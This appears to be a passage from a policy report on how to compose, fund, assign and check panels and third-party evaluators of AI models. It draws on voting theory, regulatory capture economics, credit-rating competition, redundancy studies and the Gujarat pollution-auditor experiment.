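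When members disagree this much, whoever appoints them has great power over the result. If six members of an 11-member panel put the risk at 20% and five put it at 0.12%, the panel's median is 20%. Replacing one of the six with a sceptic lowers the median to 0.12%, a change by a factor of more than 160.

The combined estimate also depends on the formula used. If the two groups are equal in size, the ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together) is about 1.5%. Since nobody on the panel believes either number, the panel would do better to publish both groups' estimates and explain why they differ.

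Unlike the forecasters, Lamont's panels had to agree on a list of winners, and they did. Members of a mixed panel may therefore agree because they have to finish, even if nobody has persuaded anyone.

### How one field can run a mixed panel

Experts from one field can hold a minority of the seats on a panel and still control it if one of them chairs it or if they staff the secretariat, the office that prepares meetings and drafts documents.

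The chair can use the order of votes. Suppose the 15 members are five biologists, five security engineers and five doctors, and they have money to test for only one danger. Their preferences, from first to last, are:

- biologists: biological weapons, medical advice, cyberattacks;
- engineers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, medical advice;
- doctors: medical advice, cyberattacks, biological weapons.

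Ten members prefer biological weapons to medical advice, ten prefer medical advice to cyberattacks, and ten prefer cyberattacks to biological weapons. Condorcet described cycles like this in the same work as his theorem. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A biologist in the chair can therefore make biological weapons win by saving that option for the last vote. Her colleagues could prevent this by voting tactically, but only if they understood the plan in time.

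The wording of a question can be just as powerful. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die on which one side is known to have a star and three others might. A person who is asked how confident to be that a star will come up could reasonably answer 1/6, but might answer 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. A secretariat that writes "could" rather than "will" into the panel's question will therefore get a more alarming report, even though the members know the same facts.

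Suppose the health ministry now rebuilds its panel with three biologists and four members from other fields. The secretariat defines a serious harm as one event that kills at least 50 people, the number in Anthropic's draft bill. If a chatbot gives thousands of patients the wrong dose and they die one at a time, their deaths don't meet this definition, so the pharmacist never gets to vote on them.

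The standard of evidence can exclude the pharmacist's concern in the same way, because disciplines accept different kinds of proof. Health policy relies mostly on trials and observational data, while economists also accept theoretical models. If the panel considers only controlled tests of the AI model, the biologists will have plenty of evidence, but the pharmacist's hospital reports won't count. The panel can then truthfully write that it found no evidence of serious medical harm that met its standard, and many readers will conclude that the model gives safe advice.

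Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question they have to answer, and would allow them to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. They also want evaluators to write a plan before testing starts that sets out the question, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators would have to record and justify any later change. The pharmacist could then see that the plan left out medical doses while there was still time to object. To make her objection count, the panel could let each field add one question that the majority can't remove.

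### Private scores, dissent, chairs and critics

Holst and Molander's *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* treats the problem of experts in a democracy as one of institutional design. They look for mechanisms to ensure that experts really are experts and use their knowledge properly. Four such mechanisms could help a mixed panel.

The best-supported safeguard is private judgement before discussion. Drug committees reached fewer unanimous votes after they stopped voting in turn. But private scores don't prevent deference by themselves. Lamont's panellists also scored proposals before they met, then deferred to specialists in the meeting. A panel should therefore keep the first scores and publish them beside the final ones, so readers can see how much the discussion changed them. First scores can also reveal a member's leanings. One of Lamont's panellists suspected that he was marking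 anthropology and history too harshly, confirmed it by calculation, and told his colleagues.

Publishing dissents lets a minority reach readers even if the chair controls the summary. But companies can use one dissenter to claim that the science is unsettled, much as tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. A panel can reduce this risk by requiring dissenters to name the finding they dispute and give their evidence, and by printing the majority's reply. Dissent still helps only members who already disagree and are prepared to say so. It would have helped the pharmacist, but not the anthropologist who felt unqualified to judge philosophy.

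Rotating the chair shares control of the agenda, but in the example of the three dangers it would only change which field got its way each year. Members could remove the chair's advantage by rating every option on a common scale, so that the order in which they consider the options doesn't matter. Short terms for chairs may also leave more power with the secretariat, whose staff stay on and know how the last report was written, so it is worth recruiting the secretariat from several fields too.

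An assigned critic is a member whose job is to argue against the draft. This addresses the problem Lamont found, because challenging someone else's discipline is less insulting when the panel has asked for it. But the critic needs to know the subject. An outsider could not have checked whether those eleven Russian books existed or covered the same ground. Colleagues may also discount objections from someone who is obliged to make them, and the forecasting studies suggest that even good critics will clarify a disagreement more often than they end it.

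The Finnish comparison suggests a simpler safeguard, appointing at least two people from every important field, preferably from different schools of thought. In the table above, a panel with two members from each of seven fields counts as 5.2 judges, fewer than a panel of 15 people from 15 fields. But each specialist then has a colleague in the same field who can contradict her, so the panel is more likely to benefit from its variety.

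One competition in Lamont's study also tried to avoid academic gatekeepers. Its chair said that it excluded people from Ivy League universities and from others that produced many applicants, such as Berkeley and Michigan, and looked for equally able scholars outside those networks. An AI panel could look beyond the few organisations that dominate safety testing, but it would lose more by doing so than a history panel would, because the field is so small.

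### Does breadth cost depth and speed?

A panel with one expert on each subject may not understand any subject well enough. In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Distinguished outsiders can't always make up for missing specialists. Britain took that risk when it set up a working party on BSE (mad cow disease) without an expert on such diseases.

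The formula for independent judges gives a rough estimate of how much depth a panel can lose before its average becomes less accurate. Fifteen specialists from one field, each with an error variance of 1, have an average with a variance of 1/1.875, or 0.53. The three-field panel matches this even if its members each have a variance of 2, because 2/3.75 is also 0.53. But if the correlation inside a field is 0.2 instead of 0.5, they can have a variance of only about 1.4. The objection is therefore stronger in fields where specialists already tend to make different mistakes.

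Some evaluation work also doesn't involve averaging people's judgments. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus takes people with the technical skills to do it, and adding a lawyer won't improve the test. A mix of disciplines matters more when a panel chooses the questions, defines harm and interprets the results.

Kalkar and colleagues would keep the depth of expertise by approving evaluators only for particular kinds of work. An organisation qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking abilities. If no single organisation knew enough, several could form a consortium or hire specialists, with one lead organisation accountable for the result. This is sensible, but the lead organisation would have much the same power as a chair and secretariat. If the same evaluator led every consortium, its definitions would shape all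 the reports, whatever the other members knew.

Speed is a harder problem while developers control the timetable. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra, and 15 people from seven fields would struggle even to meet in that time. But a mixed panel could agree its questions, definitions and standards of evidence months before a release, and a small team of specialists could then run the tests. The panel would meet again to interpret the results. If the developer released the model before that meeting, the team could publish its test results straight away, with a list of the panel's questions that were still unanswered.

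## Are several evaluators harder to capture than one?

A mixed panel is still a single body, and if a developer or a group of experts captures it, nobody else can contradict its report. A government could instead spread the work over several separate evaluators. Whether that makes capture harder depends on what each evaluator knows, who rewards them and, above all, how many of them must approve a model before its developer can release it.

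### Dividing what evaluators know

A government could give each evaluator a different part of the job. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argued that dividing regulatory tasks can protect against capture even if none of the regulators is public-spirited. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that this can help because "Chinese walls" between regulators leave each unsure what the others know, so each strikes a worse deal with the firm.

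In an example with invented numbers, a new model may have weak safeguards against biological weapons, cyberattacks, or both. Each weakness costs the developer $2 million to fix. If an evaluator reports one or both, the release is also delayed, which costs another $8 million in total.

1. A single evaluator checks for both weaknesses and finds only the biological one. She knows that her silence would save the developer $10 million, so she can ask for almost that much. To keep her honest, the government would have to offer her a reward of about $10 million for reporting.
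2. Now two evaluators check one weakness each and may not talk to each other. The first finds the biological weakness. If her colleague is about to report a cyber weakness, the release will be late anyway, and her own silence saves the developer only $2 million.
3. She doesn't know what her colleague found. If she wants to name a price that the developer will accept in either case, she can't ask for more than $2 million, and a reward slightly above that is enough to keep her honest.

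The price need not be a bribe in cash. It could be a contract, a job or access to the next model.

Laffont and Martimort's result applies when the regulators make the offers and the firm accepts them whatever it has to hide. In the example, an evaluator willing to risk a refusal might ask for $10 million. If she thinks the chance that her colleague found nothing is more than one in five, this is worth more to her on average than a safe $2 million, and the government must again pay the larger reward. The same happens if the developer makes the offer, because it knows what her silence is worth. AI developers are often in this position, since they have seen their own test results and control future access. The result also depends on the evaluators keeping their findings from each other, which is doubtful in a field whose members share offices and friends.

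Dividing the work can leave dangers undetected even if everybody is honest. If a model is dangerous only because it combines two abilities, two evaluators who each test one ability and aren't allowed to share findings could both miss the danger. Someone therefore has to put their findings together after both have reported.

Hiriart and colleagues studied a different division, between a monitor who inspects a firm before an accident and one who investigates afterwards. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. A monitor who does both jobs can spread the payments over more occasions, which makes a corrupt deal cheaper. If someone else investigates the accident, the first monitor risks having both the firm's carelessness and the deal exposed. In their model, separating the two jobs makes capture easier to prevent and leads to more investigations after accidents. Their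 example is Canada, where the Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed crews, ran airports and investigated crashes until the government created an independent board for the investigations.

At OpenAI in 2026, METR carried out both a risk assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, and an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Nothing suggests that one job compromised the other, but an investigator who had assessed a company's safeguards might have to criticise her own work. Using a different evaluator after an incident avoids this problem and costs little, because the government doesn't need two organisations to do the same job at the same time.

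Separation can also make commitments harder to undo. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) explains multiple regulators as a response to governments' limited ability to commit. In its model, dividing power between two regulators initially makes regulation less efficient, but this can be worthwhile if a single regulator would reopen deals too readily. A developer that wanted to shorten an agreed test would then have to persuade two evaluators instead of one. But when several officials can each demand something for themselves, firms pay too much in bribes, according to work by the economists Shleifer and Vishny cited by Hiriart and colleagues. The equivalent for honest evaluators would be three separate demands for documents, computing and staff time.

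### Setting evaluators against each other

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two partisans may find more evidence on both sides of a question than one neutral evaluator. A neutral evaluator's second discovery can cancel her first, which leaves her with nothing to show for her work.

Suppose a government will block a model if it sees only evidence of danger, and release it if it sees only evidence that the safeguards work. If it sees both kinds of evidence or neither, it will allow a limited release. Looking for either kind of evidence costs $24,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. The government can't tell how hard anyone looked, so it can only pay a bonus that depends on the decision.

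It first offers a single evaluator $100,000 if the model is either blocked or released. If she looks for one kind of evidence, she has a 60% chance of the bonus and expects to make $36,000 after costs. If she looks for both, she earns the bonus only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. Her expected profit is then zero, so she will stop after one search. A larger bonus widens the gap in expected profit, and a bonus for a limited release would reward her for doing nothing.

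The government then hires two advocates. One earns $100,000 if the government blocks the model, and the other earns the same amount if the government releases it. When both search, each has a 24% chance of winning (0.6 × 0.4), so the expected bonus just covers the $24,000 cost of searching. A slightly larger bonus makes searching worthwhile, since neither advocate can win without it. If each search succeeded only 25% of the time, a large enough bonus could persuade a single evaluator to look for both kinds of evidence, but that evaluator would cost 50% more than the two advocates together.

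The argument depends on bonuses being tied to the decision. A government that can judge evidence could instead pay a neutral evaluator for each useful finding, whichever side the finding supported. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for information and finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

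Unequal access is a more serious problem in AI. The developer's advocate has the model, the training data and the engineers who built it, while the critic may have only a few days. If the developer's side finds evidence for its case 60% of the time and the critic 10%, the government will see only reassuring evidence in 54% of cases and only alarming evidence in 4%. Anyone who wants to use advocates therefore has to give the critic comparable access first. The government must also be able to check the evidence, since advocates have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

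The two sides must also want different things. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a decision maker advised by two well-informed but biased experts. Consulting the second expert helps when the two are biased in opposite directions, but not when they are biased in the same direction. So a developer does not create a debate by hiring two evaluators who both favor it. A biased evaluator can still be worth hearing if she has her own sources of information. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024), a leader weighs an adviser who shares her aims but may have overlapping information against a more biased adviser with independent information.

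### How many approvals should a developer need?

Several evaluators can also answer the same question, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose there are three, each with a 30% chance of having been captured. A captured evaluator approves a dangerous model, and an honest evaluator rejects it.

Suppose each evaluator has an independent 30% chance of being captured, so a single evaluator would let a dangerous model through 30% of the time. With three evaluators, that rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³) if the developer may choose whichever it likes, because it needs only one to be captured. It falls to 2.7% (0.3³) if all three must approve, because all three would have to be captured.

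Now suppose there is a 20% chance that something the evaluators share, such as a funder or a faulty test, captures all three. Otherwise, each has an independent 12.5% chance of being captured. Each evaluator's overall chance of being captured is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so nobody who studied them one at a time would notice a difference. But the chance that all three are captured rises from 2.7% to 20%.

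Requiring several approvals also blocks safe models. If each of three evaluators wrongly rejects a safe model 10% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, at least one will object 27% of the time.

| Approval needed | Dangerous model passes, independent capture | Dangerous model passes, shared cause | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, not chosen by the developer | 30% | 30% | 10% |
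| Any one of three | 66% | 46% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 22% | 23% | 2.8% |
| All three | 2.7% | 20% | 27% |

A majority rule gives only modest protection against capture, but it rarely blocks a safe model. Requiring unanimous approval is far safer if the evaluators are independent. If a shared cause can capture them together, a third evaluator adds very little protection. In that case, two evaluators who must both approve let a dangerous model through 21% of the time and block a safe one 19% of the time. With three evaluators, those rates are about 20% and 27%. Halving the chance of the shared cause would cut the rate at which three evaluators let a dangerous model through to about 10%.

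False alarms do less harm if a single rejection leads to further tests instead of a final ban. The developer then loses some time, but a lone honest evaluator can still delay a dangerous release long enough for others to examine her evidence.

A developer can gain from evaluator shopping, or picking the evaluator most likely to approve its model, even if no evaluator is captured. Suppose three honest evaluators each independently overlook a danger 20% of the time. A developer that can try all three and publish the best result has a 49% chance of getting a dangerous model approved. A rule that all commissioned evaluations must be published would expose any rejections, but it would help only if someone with the power to act read them.

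### What happened when credit-rating agencies competed

Credit-rating agencies rate how likely companies and other borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors use the ratings for free, while borrowers usually pay for them and want good ones. For many years Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business, and American politicians and regulators called for more competition to improve the ratings.

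Becker and Milbourn tested this idea on corporate bonds in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), using the growth of Fitch, a third agency competing with Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. They could therefore check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings most in the industries where Fitch grew most.

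As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less accurate guides to the interest rates at which bonds traded and to which firms would default. In one analysis of S&P's ratings, firms with a poor grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a good one when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

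Figures from companies' accounts predicted defaults as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, and Fitch's growth was unrelated to how profitable an industry was or how much it borrowed. These findings suggest that Fitch didn't just grow in industries where defaults were harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn also addressed some other explanations by using only the part of Fitch's growth that its 1995 position predicted.

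Becker and Milbourn think competition gave the rating agencies less reason to protect their reputations. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from a misleading rating, and competition reduces those future profits. They reject the more obvious explanation, evaluator shopping, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all publicly issued, taxable American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't escape a bad rating by going to Fitch. Multiple evaluators could therefore lower each other's standards even if developers had no choice about whom to use.

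Later studies disagree about how general this is. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. It also found that tighter regulation of the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

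Becker and Milbourn themselves mention two markets where competition helped. The quality of insurance companies' ratings improved when a second agency arrived, and competition also helped among analysts who recommend shares. These analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. In both respects, AI evaluators are closer to the rating agencies than to the share analysts, because they often depend on the developer and a warning about a rare disaster may take years to test.

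In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl compares independent verification organisations to the agencies that banks paid to rate packages of loans before the 2008 crash. If one agency refused the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. Scholl expects competing verification organisations to offer the minimum the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as they can. He also doubts that customers would insist on more, because some would see a lightly checked AI system as one whose developer had concentrated on useful features.

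Scholl's example is about packaged loans, where shopping was much easier than with corporate bonds. The agencies had little public information about the packages, so a bank could avoid a rating by withholding its data. An unreleased AI model is similar, because nobody can test it without the developer's help. Once the developer releases it, anyone can run at least some tests, just as Moody's could rate a company that hadn't paid. The developer then has a much harder time avoiding unwelcome results, but they come too late to prevent the release. Shopping is therefore most dangerous before release, when the rule on who chooses the evaluator matters most.

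### Does a second checker make the first one careless?

The table of approval rules assumes that an evaluator works equally hard whether or not others are checking the same model. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this assumption about guards at nuclear power plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that the extra guards many experts wanted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make a plant less secure.

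His first reason is that an extra component can bring down all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of a jumbo jet, in which 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the remaining engines. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate, the plane would crash on 10% of flights with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Similarly, each new evaluator who holds secret test questions could leak them, and if the questions reach the developer's training data, the test is spoiled for every evaluator.

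Sagan's second reason is that people, unlike engines, know about each other. A guard who believes that a colleague will catch an intruder may pay less attention. An evaluator with four days to test a model could easily skip a tedious check that she assumes somebody else is doing. The danger is greatest if evaluators don't report which checks they skipped.

Sagan's third reason is that people protected by several checks may take more risks because they feel safer. He interprets the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Engineers worried that cold weather would make a rubber seal in a booster rocket fail. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Other accounts blame pressure to launch on time or the habits of NASA's engineers, so the case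 doesn't prove his theory. But a developer could make the same mistake by cutting its own tests because three outside teams would be examining the model.

These effects are possible in theory, but nobody knows how large they are. *Redundancy and Reliability* is a short mathematical model in which people rely on each other so much that adding more of them makes the system less reliable. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, one guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead let each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level.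 Calculating the chance that at least one guard succeeds gives these results:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, but the columns show completely different effects from adding more. Bunn finds it implausible that a sixth guard would make the whole force useless, because so many facilities use far more than six. The figures suggest that moving from one evaluator to two is more likely to help than moving from three to six.

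Bunn also points out that adding people can make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues beside them, they might fight. Likewise, an evaluator who fears losing access to a developer's models may be more willing to publish a damaging result if two others have found the same thing. But Bunn warns that hiring many guards quickly can lower standards and leave existing staff overworked. This is a serious concern in AI safety because qualified people are scarce, and new evaluators would hire many of them away from existing evaluators.

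Bunn proposed measuring the effect with mock attacks on guard forces of different sizes. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by hiding known weaknesses in a model and giving it to several evaluators. They would tell some evaluators that they were the only team and others that two more teams were testing the same model. If the second group found fewer weaknesses, Sagan's worry would be justified.

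### When several evaluators test the same model

When several organisations examine one AI model, they usually look for different things, as SecureBio and METR do. This widens coverage, but it doesn't provide a second opinion on any one result.

In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the findings that August. As competitors, they had some of the opposing interests that Dewatripont and Tirole wanted. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise couldn't show whether two evaluators would reach the same result about one model. They also shared an interest in showing that the industry could check itself.

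The o3 model allows a more direct comparison, although its developer, OpenAI, was one of the testers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath score for the released version was less than half the score OpenAI had announced, but differences in the problems or computing power used may explain much of the gap. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree this widely even on a test with objectively correct answers, and an outsider who saw only the scores might mistake the disagreement for capture.

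The joint exercises that Adan and colleagues studied don't show how far independent evaluators agree, because the institutes that led them also ran the models. METR and Redwood both investigated the Hugging Face attack, but their staff worked as one team and wrote one report. Two organisations don't provide independent checks if they rely on the same transcripts and agree on their conclusions before publishing.

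Government evaluators have begun to make their results easier to compare. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates an international network of ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agree evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers the details that made the o3 scores hard to compare: the settings used to run a model, the criteria for scoring its answers and the records to keep.

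Full replication may be impossible for tests of the most dangerous abilities. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive test data on subjects such as biological weapons. A second evaluator would then have to receive the test material in confidence, and each additional copy increases the risk of a leak.

If every evaluator uses the same test and scoring rules, a captured evaluator who reports an unusually favourable result will stand out. But the evaluators will also share any weakness in the test, the kind of common cause that made three approvals little better than one. A government could ask them all to run a small set of identical tests and spend the rest of their time on tests they designed themselves. Different results on the identical tests would show where to look again, and the evaluators' own tests might find a danger that the common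 set had missed.

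## Who should choose, pay and check the evaluators?

A government gains little from having three evaluators if the developer picks and pays all of them. The government could instead choose the evaluators, pay them, check their work, or do all three. Economists tested these three measures together in a large experiment on pollution auditors in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure what they release into the air and water. The auditor visits three times a year and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Under the original scheme, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The High Court, which had ordered the scheme, added several safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a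 row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Factories could nevertheless buy a report for $200 to $300, well below the roughly $800 it cost to take and analyse the samples at a typical textile factory.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of them came under new rules:

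1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept her.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover her costs and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
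4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned $700 per audit and the most accurate half earned $1,050.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges back-checked a sample of these too and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Such false readings were 80% less common under the new rules.

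The figures for dust in the air show how auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system had apparently made up figures that were legal but not suspiciously good. Back-checks found 59% of those factories over the limit, while the auditors had reported only 7%. The new rules greatly reduced the cheating, but auditors still reported far too many readings in the narrow band just below the limit.

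In Gujarat, several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The large improvement therefore came from changing the terms of the auditors' work, not from hiring more honest people. Much of the argument about AI evaluators is instead about who they are and whom they know.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% cut for air and water pollutants combined, but that figure isn't evidence that the air got cleaner.

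Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is because the regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories cleaned up when they expected an honest report to lead to a penalty. Accurate AI evaluations probably won't make developers fix their models unless a regulator or a customer acts on the results.

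### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures together because their sample was too small to test each one separately. They think the measures depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money. If she faces checks but the factory still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still wins her business. Random assignment won't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

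Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. This is some evidence that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They had also just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, which alone might have made them more careful.

More tentative evidence suggests that surprise back-checks do some good even when the government can't change who hires the evaluator. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at a factory under the old system began to report more accurately at other factories under that system, even though the factories still chose and paid them. The experiment doesn't show what random assignment achieves alone.

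Gujarat has since adopted part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015, but that the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019. Its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions. 3ie, which funded the experiment, suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the regulator from adopting the rest. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

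The state thus kept the assignment and fee arrangements but not the on-site checks that Duflo and colleagues considered essential. 3ie and J-PAL describe the adoption but give no figures on how accurate the audits have been since. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme and decided against it. National rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

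### Where AI differs from pollution

Two engineers who sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar readings, but two AI evaluators can honestly reach very different results, as the scores for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath showed. A back-check of an AI evaluation therefore needs to use the same model version, settings and scoring rules, and even then one disagreement proves little.

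The accuracy bonus would be particularly risky. If evaluators earn more when their results match those of whoever repeats their work, they have a reason to use the methods they expect that person to use. That would give more power to any group whose methods are already standard. Paying a fixed fee and investigating disagreements would be safer.

The number of evaluators also affects how well random assignment works. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served the participating factories, and there were hundreds of factories to audit in the two cities' regions. If there are only four evaluators, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment still prevents the developer from going back to the most lenient one, but evaluators know they will probably be assigned the same developer again.

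A lottery also doesn't remove a blind spot that the candidates share. If six of seven qualified evaluators would test only for biological weapons, a random draw will pick one of the six 86% of the time. Gujarat's back-checks are a useful example here because the engineers who repeated the private firms' work came from colleges that audited only a more polluting class of factory and never competed with those firms. A government could similarly ask a university hospital or a consumer laboratory to repeat part of an AI evaluation.

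Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. That would make sense for evaluating AI developers, whose internal systems are complicated. But longer assignments would also give the evaluator and the developer's staff more time to become friends, so a fixed term of two or three years seems a reasonable compromise.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI.

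### A common fund for AI evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues make the proposal closest to the Gujarat scheme. They would stop developers from choosing or directly paying their evaluators, and would divide the work among three kinds of organisation. A designation body would approve evaluators and later review what they produce. A fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. The evaluators would do the testing, which the designation body could not do itself.

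Evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules oversees the choice, looking first at expertise, staff and security, and comparing prices only among bids that are good enough. If several evaluators qualify, they take turns or compete. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't seek a friendlier one.

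The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when she delivers her report. She earns nothing extra for a favourable finding or for discovering more faults. The administrator doesn't see the findings, so it can't reward an evaluator for them. Part of the fund is reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the developers who paid into it nor the original evaluator can veto its use.

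The design deals well with developer capture. Its main weakness is that it gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the designation body. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund administrator that would be governed separately but housed inside that body, and that would consider the body's quality reviews when choosing evaluators. People from one expert community could therefore decide who qualifies, whose work is good and who gets the next job, all in good faith. The allocation committee faces the same risk, because its members need to understand AI evaluation and few people do.

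One way to limit that power, based on Gujarat's software, is for the committee to decide only which evaluators meet a published minimum for a job, and for a lottery to choose among them. The lottery would sometimes pass over the best candidate, which is a real drawback when only one evaluator has the right equipment. A government could also put the fund in a completely separate organisation, though this would duplicate some administration.

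### Two precedents for the money

Kalkar and colleagues base their fee system partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that oversees the auditors of American companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Public companies and securities brokers must fund it, and a company that refuses faces legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, oversees its budget. A company therefore cannot punish the board for a harsh inspection by withholding its fee.

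But the fees fund only the board, and American companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't directly hire its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. So the board is a good precedent for a securely funded body that checks evaluators, but it offers no evidence that a pooled fund can choose them.

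Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. This is a partial precedent for separating the choice of evaluator from payment. It requires no common fund, so it might appeal to a government that needs only a few AI evaluations a year.

The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies the harm done by air pollution, receives money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. The agency regulates vehicle emissions, so a study biased towards one funder is likely to annoy the other. The institute's Research Committee and Review Committee assess projects independently of the funders and of each other.

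People who commission a study have a stake in its success, so one committee could approve the plan for an AI evaluation and another could judge the finished report. The second committee would be freer to criticize the plan for leaving out medical doses, for example, because its members hadn't approved it. This would help keep one expert group from taking control only if the two committees came from different fields. Joint funding has a similar limit, because a government and a developer may both prefer a narrow, quick evaluation.

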